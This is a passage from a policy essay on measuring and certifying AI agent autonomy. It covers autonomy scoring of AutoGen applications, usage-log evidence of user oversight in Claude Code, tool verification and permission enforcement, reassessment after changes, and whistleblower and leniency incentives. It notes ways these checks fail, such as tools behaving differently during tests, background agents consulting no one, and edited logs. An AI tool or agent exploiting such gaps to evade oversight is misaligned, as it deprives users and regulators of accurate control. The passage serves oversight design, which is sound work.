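In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents, and scored each on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people and how well people can observe it. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

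Three raters agreed fairly well overall (kappa of 0.64) but poorly on which actions an application could take (0.30). Developers can add their own tools or a second toolkit, which makes the code harder to judge. The setting for human involvement can also be misleading, because one agent may consult the user while several others work in the background without consulting anyone.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes software that compares a tool's description with what the tool does when it runs. If a tool described as harmless opens an undeclared network connection, the platform can reject it, restrict it or warn the user. This could catch a false "read-only" label, as long as the tool behaves the same way during the test as it does in normal use.

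Usage logs give better evidence than self-declarations of how people use an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so a form that covered only approvals would understate their oversight.

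Logs can also show how often users change a vendor's declared default. Anthropic later reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the actions from limited information. Anthropic couldn't link separate actions to the same agent session, and customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

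For the hiring agent, logs would show a single click approving 300 rejections. The logs would be harder to interpret if a recruiter opened each file for ten seconds and agreed with every ranking, because the rankings might be good. The vendor could insert a few obviously wrong rankings to test whether the recruiter catches them, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers. A dishonest vendor could edit its own logs, so records from the customer or the cloud platform are more trustworthy.

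A platform can also enforce a declaration instead of checking it. If the vendor declares that its agent can't send email, the platform can block email. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies the user's rules before each action. A dangerous tool with a harmless description may still get through. Permissions also don't separate good decisions from bad ones, because the hiring agent needs permission to send rejections whether or not a recruiter has read the CVs.

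### Classifying again after a change

A correct classification can become wrong when the agent changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats to agents' tools, points out that tools request more permissions as developers add features and keep those permissions after the features are removed. The tier should therefore depend on the permissions a tool has now, including any it no longer needs.

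*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed record for each tool that lists its version, its exact permissions and the date they expire. A platform could refuse to run any tool that didn't match its record. The sketch is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it in production.

deVadoss proposes a stricter rule for the whole deployment. Any change to the model, instructions, tools, memory or resource limits would cancel the certificate, which would also expire after a set period. Under this rule, a vendor that updated its agent every week would need 52 assessments a year. A cheaper rule would require a new classification only after changes that could raise the tier, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Neither rule would detect a recruiter who gradually stopped reading, so the expiry date is useful even for an agent that stays the same.

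Frequent reassessment also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 successive applications in which about 30% of the versions were right at the failure limit. A regulator that used the same test every time wrongly certified at least one of them in 23% of the simulations. Halving the allowed chance of error at each attempt reduced this to 1%, but the regulator then approved only 21% of the acceptable versions instead of 94%.

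### Registers, insiders and second chances

A public register lets outsiders compare declarations, but it doesn't ensure they're true. Burnat and Davidson cite a study that found inconsistencies in the EU database where online platforms report their own moderation decisions. The study couldn't establish whether any platform had misreported on purpose.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a form can't, such as whether the vendor knew that recruiters approved rejections in bulk. If 20 employees know about a lie and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. That is enough to deter a lie worth €30,000 if L is €200,000. Whistleblowers are much less useful against honest errors, because often nobody at the company knows that the answer is wrong.

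Leniency could encourage companies to correct honest errors they discover later. Suppose a vendor learns that its label is wrong. The label saves it €30,000 (V), getting caught would cost it that saving plus another €100,000 (L), and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding out. If the vendor stays silent, it expects to lose 30% of €130,000, or €39,000. If it corrects the label and pays no fine, it loses only the €30,000 saving. But if the regulator fines it more than €9,000 for coming forward, silence becomes cheaper. There is no record yet of how providers respond to this choice under the EU's high-risk rules. Leniency should also end once an inspection begins, because otherwise a company could lie and confess only when the inspector arrived.
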